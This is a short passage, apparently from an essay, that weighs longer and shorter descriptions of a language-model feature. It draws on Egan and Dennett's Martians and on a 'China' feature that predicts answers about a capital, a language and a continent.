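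The longer description is safer, and Anthropic would have avoided a mistake in July by using it. But unlike the shorter one, it does not predict what the model would do with an untried kind of evidence. Such predictions are how the researchers were able to find fault with the shorter description. Egan can accept all this, since she never denied that a gloss could be useful or that a bad one could mislead. But the label "China" allowed researchers to predict how one change would affect answers about a capital, a language and a continent. Like Dennett's Martians, someone who knew the pattern only by its coordinates would have had no reason to group these effects together.
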